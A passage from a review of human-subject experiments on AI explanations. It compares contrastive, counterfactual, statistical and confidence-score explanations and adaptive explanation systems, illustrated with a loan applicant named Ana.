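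The extra effort may come from using a foil that people had learned only minutes earlier. Ana doesn't need to memorize last year's approval to compare it with this year's refusal. The experiment is a better guide to explanations that compare a system with something unfamiliar, such as an older version the user has never seen.

### Persuasion, reliance and correct decisions

For their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited another 45 people and had the diabetes system give wrong advice in a third of the practice cases by applying some rules at the wrong threshold. For example, a higher dose was right whenever the temperature was above 26°C, but the system treated heat as a reason for one only above 31°C. Participants learned after each practice case whether their decision had been right. In the 30 test cases that followed, the researchers measured persuasion by how often people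 followed the advice, right or wrong, and task performance by how often they chose the right dose.

People followed the advice significantly more often when it came with a contrastive explanation, whether rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001), than when it came with no explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and the exclusion affected the analysis. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of right decisions (p = 0.19).

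The persuasion measure combines warranted and unwarranted reliance, but comparing it with accuracy gives some indication of the balance between them. Participants chose between a higher and a lower dose, so each extra piece of right advice they accepted added a correct decision, and each extra piece of wrong advice removed one. If people follow more advice and their accuracy stays the same, they must be accepting as many extra wrong pieces as right ones. Accuracy rose slightly in the experiment, so participants may have accepted slightly more extra right advice than wrong. With about 15 people in each group, a moderate improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

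A newer trial suggests that the kind of counterfactual may matter. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared point counterfactuals, which give one set of new values, with interval counterfactuals, which give ranges. A point counterfactual for Ana is "With debts of 8 instead of 12, you would get the loan." As an earlier calculation showed, she would still be refused if her income fell from 30 to 29 in the meantime. An interval counterfactual might be "With debts anywhere from 4 to 6 and an income anywhere from 28 to 32, you would get the loan." Even the worst combination in those ranges, an income of 28 and debts of 6, scores 0.1 with her missed payment included. Ana would have to reduce her debts further to meet the interval counterfactual, but it allows for small changes in her circumstances.

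The trial randomly assigned 236 people to four groups, all of which estimated house prices with the help of an AI system's predictions. One group had no explanations, and the other three had attributions, point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, respectively. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000 euros. The table shows, on a standardized scale, how much smaller each group's errors were than those of the group without explanations.

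| Explanation | Reduction in error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | 0.164 | below 0.05 |

Later, participants chose between making their own estimate and letting the AI system answer. The group with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations when all the facts about a house were visible, but not when some were hidden. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations.

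Röber and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation, but the gap between interval and point counterfactuals is small, and the researchers found no significant differences between the types of explanation. The trial gives designers a reason to test intervals but does not justify abandoning point counterfactuals. No explanation helped participants predict the AI's estimate for a new house, which agrees with the insulin experiment from five years earlier.

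Choosing the AI was probably sensible in this trial, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the researchers did not vary how accurate the system was, so they can't tell whether people with interval counterfactuals would have relied on it less if it had been worse.

### Why the results disagree

These trials compared contrastive explanations with different alternatives, and their foils came from different places.

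| Trial | Alternative to the contrast | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | Full explanation, or none | Another possible action |
| Maruf and colleagues | Basic explanation | An outcome that background figures made plausible |
| Ahn and colleagues | Complete explanation, or similar cases | A different outcome for the user or someone else |
| Brown and colleagues | Attribution or rule | A risk below the top 5% |
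| van der Waa and colleagues | No explanation | The advice that the system did not give |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Complete explanation | A rule that participants had memorized |
| Röber and colleagues | Attribution, or none | A price 50,000 euros lower |

Participants did not name the foil themselves in any of these trials. Maruf and colleagues came closest by using foils that a reader might plausibly have expected, and they found the largest benefit among readers whom the prediction had surprised. The other foils came from the task or the software. A clinician or house-price estimator may never have wondered about the alternative in the counterfactual, so weak results for these foils are poor evidence for or against contrasts that answer a question the user has asked. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people whose own choice served as the foil did no better than those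 given a predicted foil.

The contrastive explanations also differed in how much information they gave. Winikoff's were shorter than the explanations they were compared with, while those of Maruf and colleagues were longer. People can notice what a shorter explanation leaves out only when they see it beside a longer one. This could be why Winikoff's participants trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations but did not consistently prefer them to full ones in direct comparisons. It could also have improved the rankings of complete explanations in Ahn and colleagues' study.

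Some of the tests required knowledge that a contrast doesn't provide. A contrastive explanation of one case may show which factor decided it, and people given contrastive rules did learn to identify that factor. To predict a new case, they also need to know how the factors combine. If Ana learns that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she still can't work out whether the lender would approve someone with a missed payment and an income of 40. In the exercise experiment, people did learn from contrasts, but those contrasts contained facts about the exercises themselves, such as that pilates improves flexibility, and the final test was about choosing exercises.

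### Beliefs about the world

A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model and still mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments on salaries. People with high salaries may be more likely to rent penthouses, so a model could use penthouse rental to predict salary, but renting a penthouse doesn't raise anyone's salary.

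In the first experiment, 93 people in the United Kingdom and Ireland read about a friend, Tom, who wants to earn more. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree or the sector Tom works in, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse, were more likely to result from a high salary. The rest, such as an office plant, seemed irrelevant.

A control group of 30 considered the factors without hearing about any AI system. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used the factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group of 32 also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

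For each factor, participants answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether they would expect people with that factor to have higher salaries, which measures how well they think it predicts salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more, which the researchers used to measure causal belief. Participants also rated their confidence in their first answer.

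People who saw counterfactuals were significantly more willing to recommend the changes than either the control group or the group that saw only the prediction (p < 0.001 for each). The prediction alone had no significant effect on recommendations (p = 0.74). It did make people think the factors were better predictors of salary, but adding counterfactuals did not significantly increase that belief further (p = 0.36). Counterfactuals therefore seem to have made people more willing to treat the factors as causes without making them think the factors were much better predictors.

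The effect came from seven of the nine factors, where higher recommendations were more likely to be a mistake. It did not appear for the other two, education and sector, which the control group already tended to recommend. The overall effect was small. The researchers considered the first experiment too small to be reliable, so they repeated it with 271 people. The counterfactuals again raised recommendations above those of the group that saw only the prediction. This time, seeing the prediction alone also raised recommendations above the control group's (p = 0.02), so people may draw some causal conclusions even without an explanation.

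The second experiment also tested a correction. Half the participants in each condition saw a note before the questions and a reminder of it with each factor. For participants shown counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor's correlation with salary doesn't mean it causes higher salary, and that the explanations also described these correlations. Among these participants, the note significantly reduced willingness to recommend the changes (p = 0.01), to a level not significantly different from that of participants who saw only the prediction. It had no significant effect in the other groups or on how well participants thought the factors predicted salary.

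Tešić and Hahn say the note weakened the effect, which is fair, since the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the note removed it completely. Participants may also have taken the counterfactuals as a hint that they should recommend the changes, and the repeated note as a hint that they should not. An applicant would probably give less attention to a single warning at the bottom of a letter than participants gave to the repeated note.

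For a lender, the risk depends on whether the counterfactual is about getting the loan or repaying it. The AI system in the experiment only predicts Tom's salary, so changing its prediction would not change what he earns. Ana's lender, by contrast, acts on its model's output, so "With debts of 8, you would get the loan" is sound advice about getting the loan, provided that nothing else changes. It is not evidence that paying off debt would make her more likely to repay. The lender should state this limit beside the counterfactual, much as the researchers repeated their note with each factor.

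## Effects of statistical explanations in experiments

Few experiments seem to have tested a statistical explanation directly against a contrastive one. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) came closest. It studied chatbots that ask about a person's symptoms and suggest a diagnosis. The ten commercial symptom checkers it examined typically justified a diagnosis by citing one or two symptoms, or by giving how many people with the same symptoms had received it.

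In their experiment, 750 people in the United Kingdom each watched a three-minute video of a simulated conversation with a chatbot. It ended with a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot either gave no explanation or gave one of these three:

| Explanation | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Slow onset of headache, nausea | Severe pain at the temples, painful scalp and jaw |
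| Count | 8,217 people with your symptoms had a migraine | 8,217 people with your symptoms had temporal arteritis |
| Counterfactual | Without the nausea, the suggestion would have been a tension headache | Without the scalp and jaw pain, the suggestion would have been a migraine |

Participants then answered 12 questions about trust, such as whether they had faith in the system and whether they understood the explanation. Their answers did not differ significantly between the four groups for either migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09), though the evidence of a difference was stronger for temporal arteritis.

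It isn't even clear whether people trusted the count more or less than the counterfactual, because Woodcock and colleagues scaled the averages they report separately within each type of explanation.

### Whether the need for information decides

Woodcock and colleagues conclude that an explanation affects trust when people lack information. On this account, most people know enough about migraine to judge the diagnosis themselves, while a diagnosis of temporal arteritis leaves them wanting to know more. This trial gives the idea little support, though it is plausible and fits Maruf and colleagues' finding that people valued a contrast most when a prediction surprised them.

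The researchers analysed each disease separately. Their conclusion requires a test of whether the type of explanation mattered more for one disease than for the other, but they did not report one. If explanations had no effect on trust for either disease, at least one of the two tests would still give a p-value of 0.09 or lower about 17% of the time.

They also did not measure what participants knew, but assumed that people know more about migraine because it is common, affecting about one person in seven. The two diseases also differ in how alarming they are. About 90% of the people who saw the diagnosis of temporal arteritis considered it moderately or very serious, compared with 30% for migraine, and the video ended with the chatbot calling for immediate medical attention. Alarm could therefore have made people read the explanation more critically, regardless of what they knew about the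 disease.

Trust differed significantly between the two diseases among people who saw the symptoms (p = 0.001) and, narrowly, among those who saw the count (p = 0.049). However, it also differed among people who saw no explanation (p = 0.006), so the disease itself or something else in the video must have affected their answers.

Of the 195 participants who left a comment, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. Such comments were equally common for both diagnoses, although a lack of information should have led to more of them for temporal arteritis. These participants seem to have had a foil in mind, such as a stroke, that none of the explanations addressed. A statistical explanation could address it by giving the share of people with these symptoms who turned out to have each disease, including the dangerous ones.

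The count of 8,217 couldn't do this because it had no denominator, so it could have been 82% of the people with those symptoms or less than 1%. The number was also the same for both diseases, even though one is far rarer. Woodcock and colleagues deliberately left out the more usual "8 out of 10" because probabilities are known to affect how people judge explanations. They chose a large number because people in pilot interviews took smaller ones as a sign of less advanced AI. Participants may therefore have treated the count as a sign of how much data the system had. The trial didn't test the wording that real symptom checkers use, or any statistical explanation that states a rate.

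None of the participants had symptoms of their own, and someone in pain who is deciding whether to go to hospital might read the same number much more carefully. Because a doctor had checked that both diagnoses fit the symptoms, the trial can't show whether a large count makes people accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Percentages in place of reasons

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more types of explanation, including two that used percentages. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, they asked 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and decisions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its answers were wrong. One group saw a table of each answer's probability, and another saw the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer. The counterfactual group saw the second most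 likely answer and how the story would have to change to make it right.

The table shows the results for five of the eight groups. The explainability score is the sum of 30 ratings from 1 to 7, and a separate questionnaire measures trust.

| Explanation | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Percentages of experts | 166 | 60.5 |
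| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

Participants rated the table of probabilities significantly lower for explainability than every other type of explanation. Only the counterfactual scored significantly higher than no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, number of correct answers, or how often they accepted the agent's advice, whether right or wrong. With about 36 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

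The low rating for probabilities is unsurprising, because many of the questionnaire's items were about whether participants could follow the agent's reasoning or repeat its steps, and a list of probabilities contains none of that reasoning. The ratings are good evidence that people don't regard a probability as an answer to "How did you get this?" But they don't show whether a probability helps someone who wants to know how likely the answer is to be right.

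Showing the percentage of experts who voted for each answer scored 21 points higher than showing a table of probabilities (p = 0.025), though both gave a percentage for each answer. The expert percentages were written in a sentence, which may have been easier to read. People may also find experts' votes a better reason to accept an answer than a model's own estimate.

Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, and whenever the agent was wrong, they wrote one that supported its answer. A well-calibrated system would tend to give lower probabilities on the questions it gets wrong, which might help people notice its mistakes, but this experiment did not test that.

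People may also object to a percentage on moral grounds. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people how just they found automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance. The study used four styles of explanation. One gave outcome statistics for people in the same demographic groups as the person concerned. The other three described how much each input counted, what changes would have altered the decision, and a similar earlier case.

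The participants' objections included a loss of dignity and being judged by generalisations about other people, as the remark in the title suggests. But in the numerical ratings, the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When participants saw only one style, differences between the situations they judged hid any effect of the explanation. An applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the result for participants who saw one style is probably the better guide to how Ana would react.

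Binns and colleagues measured perceived justice, which can change independently of belief. Ana might read that most borrowers her age default, believe it, and become more convinced that the lender treated her unfairly. A rate for people with her score would be less open to this objection because it reflects her finances.

### Ratings by similar users

Websites that recommend films and books provided some of the earliest evidence on statistical explanations. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl tested 21 displays on 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Each display accompanied a recommendation for an unnamed film, and users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see it.

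The most convincing display was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with the ratings grouped into good, middling and bad. It received an average score of 5.25, compared with about 4.5 when users saw no supporting data. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time scored nearly as high. But the film's average rating among all users came last, at about 3.9, so adding a statistic could make a recommendation less convincing. Users seem to have wanted figures about people like them or about the system's record with them.

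Those ratings measured how well each display persuaded people to see a film, and nobody checked whether they would have enjoyed it. The bar chart had an advantage here because most MovieLens ratings were favourable, so charts of them usually looked encouraging.

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested explanations in a book recommender in 2005. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation for recommending it, then again after reading about the book itself. If an explanation gives people an accurate idea of a book, the two ratings should match. When the explanation was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, the first rating was higher than the second on average. The two ratings were closer when the explanation was based on the book's content or on the user's own earlier ratings.

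The chart is probably weak because such recommenders choose items that similar users liked, so it will look good for nearly every recommendation, including those the user will dislike. A more informative explanation would show how often users went on to like a recommended book when its chart looked like this one.

A lender could make the same mistake with its loan officers. If it showed them the default rate of borrowers like the applicant only when that rate was high, they would see an alarming figure beside every refusal and learn nothing about which refusals were wrong. They would also need to see the figures for approved applicants and some of the model's past errors.

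### Statistics compared with stories

Persuasion researchers have tested statistical evidence for longer, usually against stories about one person. In 2015 Simone Zebregs and colleagues combined 15 studies in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*. Statistical evidence influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers suggest this is because beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning, and intentions more on feeling.

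A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found statistical evidence somewhat more persuasive than anecdotes overall. In 2020, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics had more influence when people were not very emotionally involved, and anecdotes had more when they were, for example when a message concerned a serious threat to their health.

Suppose Ana is considering the same loan from a second lender at a higher interest rate. If the first lender tells her that 14 of 40 past borrowers with scores close to hers repaid, she may change her estimate of her own chances of repaying. A story about Ben, who defaulted, may do more to stop her from signing, but it is weaker evidence because the lender could just as easily have told her about Cara, who repaid. If the first lender wants Ana's decision to reflect her real chances, it can use a story to illustrate the repayment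 rate, provided that it also shows her the rate.

This research is only indirect evidence about AI explanations. Most of the messages were meant to persuade, often about health, and success meant that people moved towards the recommended view. The studies also compared statistics with stories, so they don't show how a statistic would compare with a contrast, which can be just as impersonal. Still, the results differed for beliefs and intentions, which is another reason for a trial to measure both.

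### Confidence scores

Many AI systems show a confidence score with their predictions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested these scores with a system that predicted strangers' incomes. Seeing the score for each prediction helped people match their trust to how likely the system was to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people can correct a system only if they have information the system lacks.

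Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied confidence scores in fact-checking. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group received no explanation, a second read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain.

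The written explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16) or on their trust in the system. People given only the number used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, very close to the average for all three groups. 83% of them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given written explanations.

Participants used 63% of verdicts with a certainty above 50%, but only 47% of those below it. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts could be sensible in real use, but it was unwarranted in this experiment because the researchers had balanced the claims so that these verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Participants had no way of knowing this. Some of the difference may also come from the claims themselves, since there were only eight. Everyone saw a percentage, so the trial can't show how people would have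 behaved without one.

The meaning of such a number can also be unclear. In one example, the system labeled a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's probability is spread over the possible answers, so it was not the probability that the label was correct. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%. A reader could easily misread the 31% as meaning that the claim was 69% likely to be true.

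### Explaining the score itself

Users who see a confidence score often want to know why it is that high or low. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) answered this question by combining the two main forms of explanation. Their software looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would move the score past a chosen level without changing the prediction. For example, a model predicted with a score of 57.8% that a man earned less than $50,000. If he had been a manager instead of a service worker, the prediction would have been the same, but the score would have been 30.1%.

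The lender could give Ana a similar answer: "We estimate a 35% chance that you would repay. With debts of 10 instead of 12, the estimate would be 43%, and we would still refuse the loan." Ana would then know how much the estimate depends on her debts, and that paying off 2,000 would not be enough.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, half with a model that predicted income and half with one that predicted whether employees would leave their jobs. Participants picked which of three people the model would be most confident about. One group saw only the people's details and the model's predictions. The others also saw counterfactuals, either in a table or as a graph of how the score changed with one input. In both tasks, participants who saw either kind of counterfactual did better and reported more trust than those without explanations (p < 0.005 for each comparison).

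The group without explanations never saw a confidence score, so the benefit could have come from the scores, the counterfactuals or both. A group that saw the scores without the counterfactuals would have made the comparison much more useful. Some questions also required participants to do little more than look up the answer. For example, a participant who had just read that the score was higher for a service worker than for a manager could use this when asked to choose between people in those jobs. Le and colleagues also didn't test whether people made better decisions with the model or noticed when it was wrong, so the extra trust may not have been warranted.

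Participants' written reasons show how they misread the tables. The employee data recorded some categories, such as job level, as numbers. Many people assumed that the score must rise or fall steadily with those numbers, even when it was highest in the middle. This mistake accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers about categories among people who saw tables in that task. The graph reduced the number to 21. Word labels would probably have helped too, since nobody made this mistake in the income task, which used them.

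The confidence score in this study was the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, not the probability of the predicted answer. A score of 57.8% therefore meant that the model gave its prediction a probability of about 79%. The lender's model gives Ana a 65% probability of default and a 35% probability of repayment, so its confidence by this measure would be only 30%. If the lender wrote "confidence: 30%" in its letter, Ana would probably think that the prediction was more likely to be wrong than right.

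### Numbers as a sign of reliability

Statistics can also affect belief when they appear in the evidence behind an output. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents, and participants guessed how reliable the documents were from their format, language and, most often, use of statistics. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable. The researchers conclude that the numbers alone made the documents seem credible, and they urge caution about how people may interpret statistical evidence.

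The caution is reasonable, but it rests on comments rather than a controlled comparison. The instructions had also told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable, which may be why this person described the sources as respectable. To test the idea, researchers could give some people a document with statistics and others the same document with words such as "most" or "rarely" in place of the statistics, then vary whether the claims were true.

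### Correlations as answers to "why"

In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether statistics make weak explanations convincing. They were concerned about software that answers "why" questions by searching data for correlations. When a user asked one commercial tool why Massachusetts had such high scores in a school mathematics test, it pointed to the state's low rate of teenage pregnancy.

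In the first of two experiments, 200 people saw nine answers of this kind about American states. Three gave reasonable causes, such as low employment leading to poverty, three gave unreasonable ones, such as a low rate of obesity leading to high house prices, and three were hard to judge. One group saw only the causal claims. A second group also saw a scatterplot of the two measures for each claim, a third saw the scatterplot and a sentence describing the correlation, and a fourth saw both of these and a warning that correlation is not causation. Everyone rated their agreement with each claim and their trust in the system from −3 to +3.

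| | Claim only | Scatterplot | Scatterplot and description | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: reasonable claims | 1.95 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 1.65 |
| Agreement: claims that were hard to judge | 0.04 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Agreement: unreasonable claims | −1.44 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the system | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The scatterplots made unreasonable claims significantly more believable, though on average people still disagreed with those claims. The scatterplots had a similar effect on claims that were hard to judge, but little effect on reasonable claims, which people already accepted. Trust was also higher with a scatterplot, but the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). A study that measured only trust might therefore have found no clear effect.

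Some increase in belief can be justified, because two things are more likely to be strongly correlated if one causes the other than if they are unrelated. But the researchers took all nine claims from pairs of measures that were already strongly correlated. Every claim, sensible or not, would come with an impressive scatterplot, so the scatterplots could not help distinguish good claims from bad ones. Any software that searches hundreds of measures and shows users only the strongest correlations has the same problem. If Ana's lender used such software, it might tell her that people who apply after midnight default more often, and show her a convincing chart.

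Adding the warning to the display significantly lowered agreement with the reasonable claims but not with the unreasonable ones. It also made people less willing to say that a scatterplot of an unnamed measure implied causation, so they had understood the general point but did not apply it to the unreasonable claims. The repeated note in Tešić and Hahn's experiment worked better, perhaps because it referred to the particular factor participants were judging.

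Law and colleagues excluded 123 people for failing checks or giving meaningless answers, and they describe the data quality as poor. In the second experiment, with 200 new participants and only reasonable claims, they found none of these effects. People may pay more attention to a chart or a warning when some of the answers they see are obviously odd.

### Statistical literacy and the stakes

People who understand statistics may respond differently to statistical explanations. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants answered 14 questions on basic statistics, then read about algorithms used in 12 situations. Six had low stakes, such as recommending restaurants or music, and six had high stakes, such as hiring, court decisions and priority for medical care. For each situation,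 participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm regularly and to recommend it.

People with higher statistics scores trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when they were high. When the description included a sentence on how the algorithm works, the researchers estimated from their model that people who got every statistics question right would trust it about 0.6 points more at low stakes, and about 0.6 points less at high stakes, than people who got every question wrong. The researchers suggest that people who know statistics understand that a method can be accurate on average and still fail badly in an individual case, which matters more when the decision is about someone's job or health.

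Statistical knowledge may not be the cause of this association. People who know more statistics may also differ in education, work or experience of algorithms, and the researchers could adjust for only some of these differences. The situations also had no right or wrong outputs, so there is no way to tell whose level of trust was better justified.

The sentence on how the algorithm worked named a statistical technique and reported high accuracy without giving a figure. On its own, it had no significant effect on trust. But when the stakes were low, the link between statistical knowledge and trust was stronger with the sentence (about 0.6 points) than without it (about 0.25). Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that technical terms such as "clustering" may have been too difficult for many participants.

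Loan decisions matter a lot to applicants, so applicants who know statistics may well be harder to convince with a percentage than those who don't. Applicants who know statistics are also more likely to ask how many borrowers the figure comes from and how many of them repaid, and the lender can answer both questions from its records.

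## Adapting the explanation to the user during use

An applicant who reads a percentage and then asks how many borrowers it comes from has moved on to a new question. A letter can't follow her there, but software that explains in conversation can. Suppose Ana types "Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year?" into the lender's chat window. A fully adaptive system would take six steps:

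1. Recognise the question and its purpose. Ana is comparing this year with last year, perhaps because she wants to contest the refusal.
2. Pick a form. Her question names a foil, so the answer should be contrastive.
3. Generate the explanation. The two applications differ only in the missed payment.
4. Check it against the model. With the missed payment removed, the score is 0.2 and the model approves her.
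5. Watch the reaction. Ana replies, "But lots of people miss a payment and still pay you back."
6. Revise. Her reply is about frequency, so the system changes form and tells her that 45% of borrowers with one missed payment repaid, compared with 64% of the others.

Existing systems automate only some of these steps.

### One question through MetaExplainer

*MetaExplainer* covers the first three steps for a model that predicts diabetes. The software supports five forms of explanation: contrastive, counterfactual and case-based explanations, rationales (the reasons for an output) and data explanations (what data the model used and how). It does not support statistical explanations.

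In the paper's worked example, the user asks about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index of 18, for whom the model predicts diabetes. A language model turns the question into a logical formula containing the man's details and labels it as a request for a rationale. The software then searches Chari and colleagues' catalogue for tools that can produce a rationale, and runs one that extracts if-then rules. Another language model writes up the result.

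The answer contains two rules: people with a BMI of 32.25 or less don't have diabetes, and people with a BMI above 37.05 do. The man's BMI falls under the first rule, so the explanation supports the opposite of the prediction it is meant to explain. The software also looks for similar patients and finds none, which is unsurprising because all the patients in the dataset are women. It reports averages anyway, including a diabetes rate of 30%, without making clear which patients they describe. A reader could easily take 30% to be the man's risk.

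Applying the rules to the man's own details would have exposed the contradiction, but the software has no such step. Across 170 explanations, the final text scored only 25% for faithfulness to the tools' output. (The 70% in the paper's abstract is for the feature attributions produced at an earlier stage.)

The language model also had difficulty recognising the type of question. In a test with 53 questions, it correctly labelled all three counterfactual questions and 11 of the 12 that called for a rationale, but only one of the 14 case-based questions and none of the five contrastive ones. The experiments date from spring 2024, and current models would probably do much better. But a better model would not fix how the software builds contrastive explanations. The software starts from SHAP attributions, which contain no foil, and its template accepts a fact, a foil or both, so an answer can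 pass as contrastive without mentioning any alternative.

### Several forms for one intent

Wijekoon and colleagues start from the idea that one explanation often won't satisfy a user's intent. Their Intent Fulfilment Framework links each of the five intents to questions, and each question to one or more forms of explanation. When several forms could answer a question, designers recommend one and offer the rest as follow-ups, which can complement, replace or validate the first explanation.

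If Ana asks what she could change, the recommended answer might be the counterfactual about debts of 8. A counterfactual about her income would complement it. To validate the debt counterfactual, the lender could show her that it approved a past applicant with her income, debts of 8 and one missed payment. That would be good evidence that the counterfactual is true of the model, but it wouldn't show that the model correctly predicts who repays.

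The researchers tested the framework with a chatbot that explained loan decisions to 54 people playing applicants. One group of 25 received only the recommended explanation for each question, while the other 29 could also ask for follow-ups. The second group reported higher satisfaction on a six-item questionnaire and spent longer talking to the chatbot, about 18 minutes compared with 13.

The follow-ups may not have caused the difference between the groups, because the second group also received a plain-language note with each explanation and the first group never did. Several people in the first group complained that their explanations were too technical, and some asked for more text, so the notes alone could have produced the difference. Wijekoon and colleagues report no significance tests for the questionnaire, and they didn't measure whether anyone understood the model or relied on it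 appropriately.

Ten people in the follow-up group explored only two intents, compared with two people in the other group. The researchers take this as a sign that follow-ups met people's needs. It could also mean that people were tired after a longer conversation.

### Explaining to someone with a different model

The systems described so far respond to what the user asks. A more ambitious approach is to represent what the user believes and work out what would correct it. In 2017 Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed this for planning software and called it model reconciliation. The system and the user have different models of what each action requires, achieves and costs, so a plan that is optimal in the system's model may look foolish to the user. An explanation is a set of true corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model too. The smallest such set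 is called a minimal complete explanation.

One of their examples is a robot that tucks in its arms and crouches before it moves. This looks pointless to someone who doesn't know that the robot can't move safely otherwise. The explanation only needs to correct the person's understanding of what moving requires, and can leave out the rest of the robot's model.

The same method works for Ana's loan. Suppose she thinks that the lender ignores missed payments and gives each thousand of income 0.11 points instead of 0.10. By her reckoning, her score is

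−1 + 0.11 × 30 − 0.15 × 12 = 0.5

and the lender should have approved her. Correcting only her belief about income gives 0.2, which is still an approval. Correcting only her belief about missed payments gives −0.3, a refusal. The minimal complete explanation is therefore that a missed payment takes off 0.8.

This leaves her other mistake uncorrected. If she now calculates the income she needs, she will get 33 instead of 36. A minimal explanation is enough to make sense of one decision but may not be enough for the user's next one.

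The method also requires the system to know what the user believes. In 2018 Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues relaxed this requirement by looking for corrections that would work for every model the user might plausibly hold. The resulting explanation is often longer, and the user may not need all of it.

Bayesian accounts handle the uncertainty with probabilities. In a well-known version, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 to describe how people choose words, the speaker predicts what a listener would believe after each possible statement. The speaker then favours statements with a high value of

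ln P(truth | statement) − cost of the statement

where P is the listener's probability and the cost might reflect length.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that her income was too low, a 30% chance that her debts were too high and a 10% chance that the missed payment made the difference. The lender could say "An income of 30 can be enough", which has no penalty, or "An income of 30 with debts of 12 can be enough", which has a penalty of 0.5. The short statement rules out income, which raises the probability of the missed payment to 25%, so its value is ln 0.25, or −1.39. The longer statement leaves only the missed payment, so its value is ln 1 − 0.5, or −0.5. The lender should therefore choose the longer one. For an applicant who had already ruled out debts, both statements would leave only the missed payment, and the shorter one would be better.

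The formula's result depends on what the speaker wants the listener to believe. If the lender replaced "truth" with "Ana accepts the refusal", it might tell her that an income of 36 would have been enough, because she already suspects that income was the problem.

### Adapting wording and detail

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, software that explains plans for teams of robots and construction workers. COMPASS chooses the tone, layout and level of detail of an explanation, but can't change its form, and a language model writes the text. COMPASS can't observe the user's attention and understanding directly, so it estimates them and picks the combination of tone, layout and detail that this kind of user is most likely to accept.

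Its estimates of acceptance come from past feedback:

(accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

In an invented scenario, AI experts have accepted explanations written as paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, for an estimated acceptance rate of 77%. Later, after 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate falls to 38%, and COMPASS switches to a numbered list. When an expert returns at the end of a long day, COMPASS predicts low attention and switches to a few bullet points.

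The researchers showed 32 people an explanation, asked what tone, layout and level of detail they preferred, then showed them a new version that followed their choices. Participants rated all three aspects of both versions. For the construction plan, the 15 AI experts raised 21 ratings and lowered 10, and the 13 non-experts raised 16 and lowered 13. The four specialists in finance and management raised 3 and lowered 7.

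People had stated their preferences, so the study didn't test whether COMPASS can infer them. Many were no happier even when they got the explanation they had asked for. One reason may be that the settings were hard to notice. Of the 19 people whose first explanation was supposed to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary.

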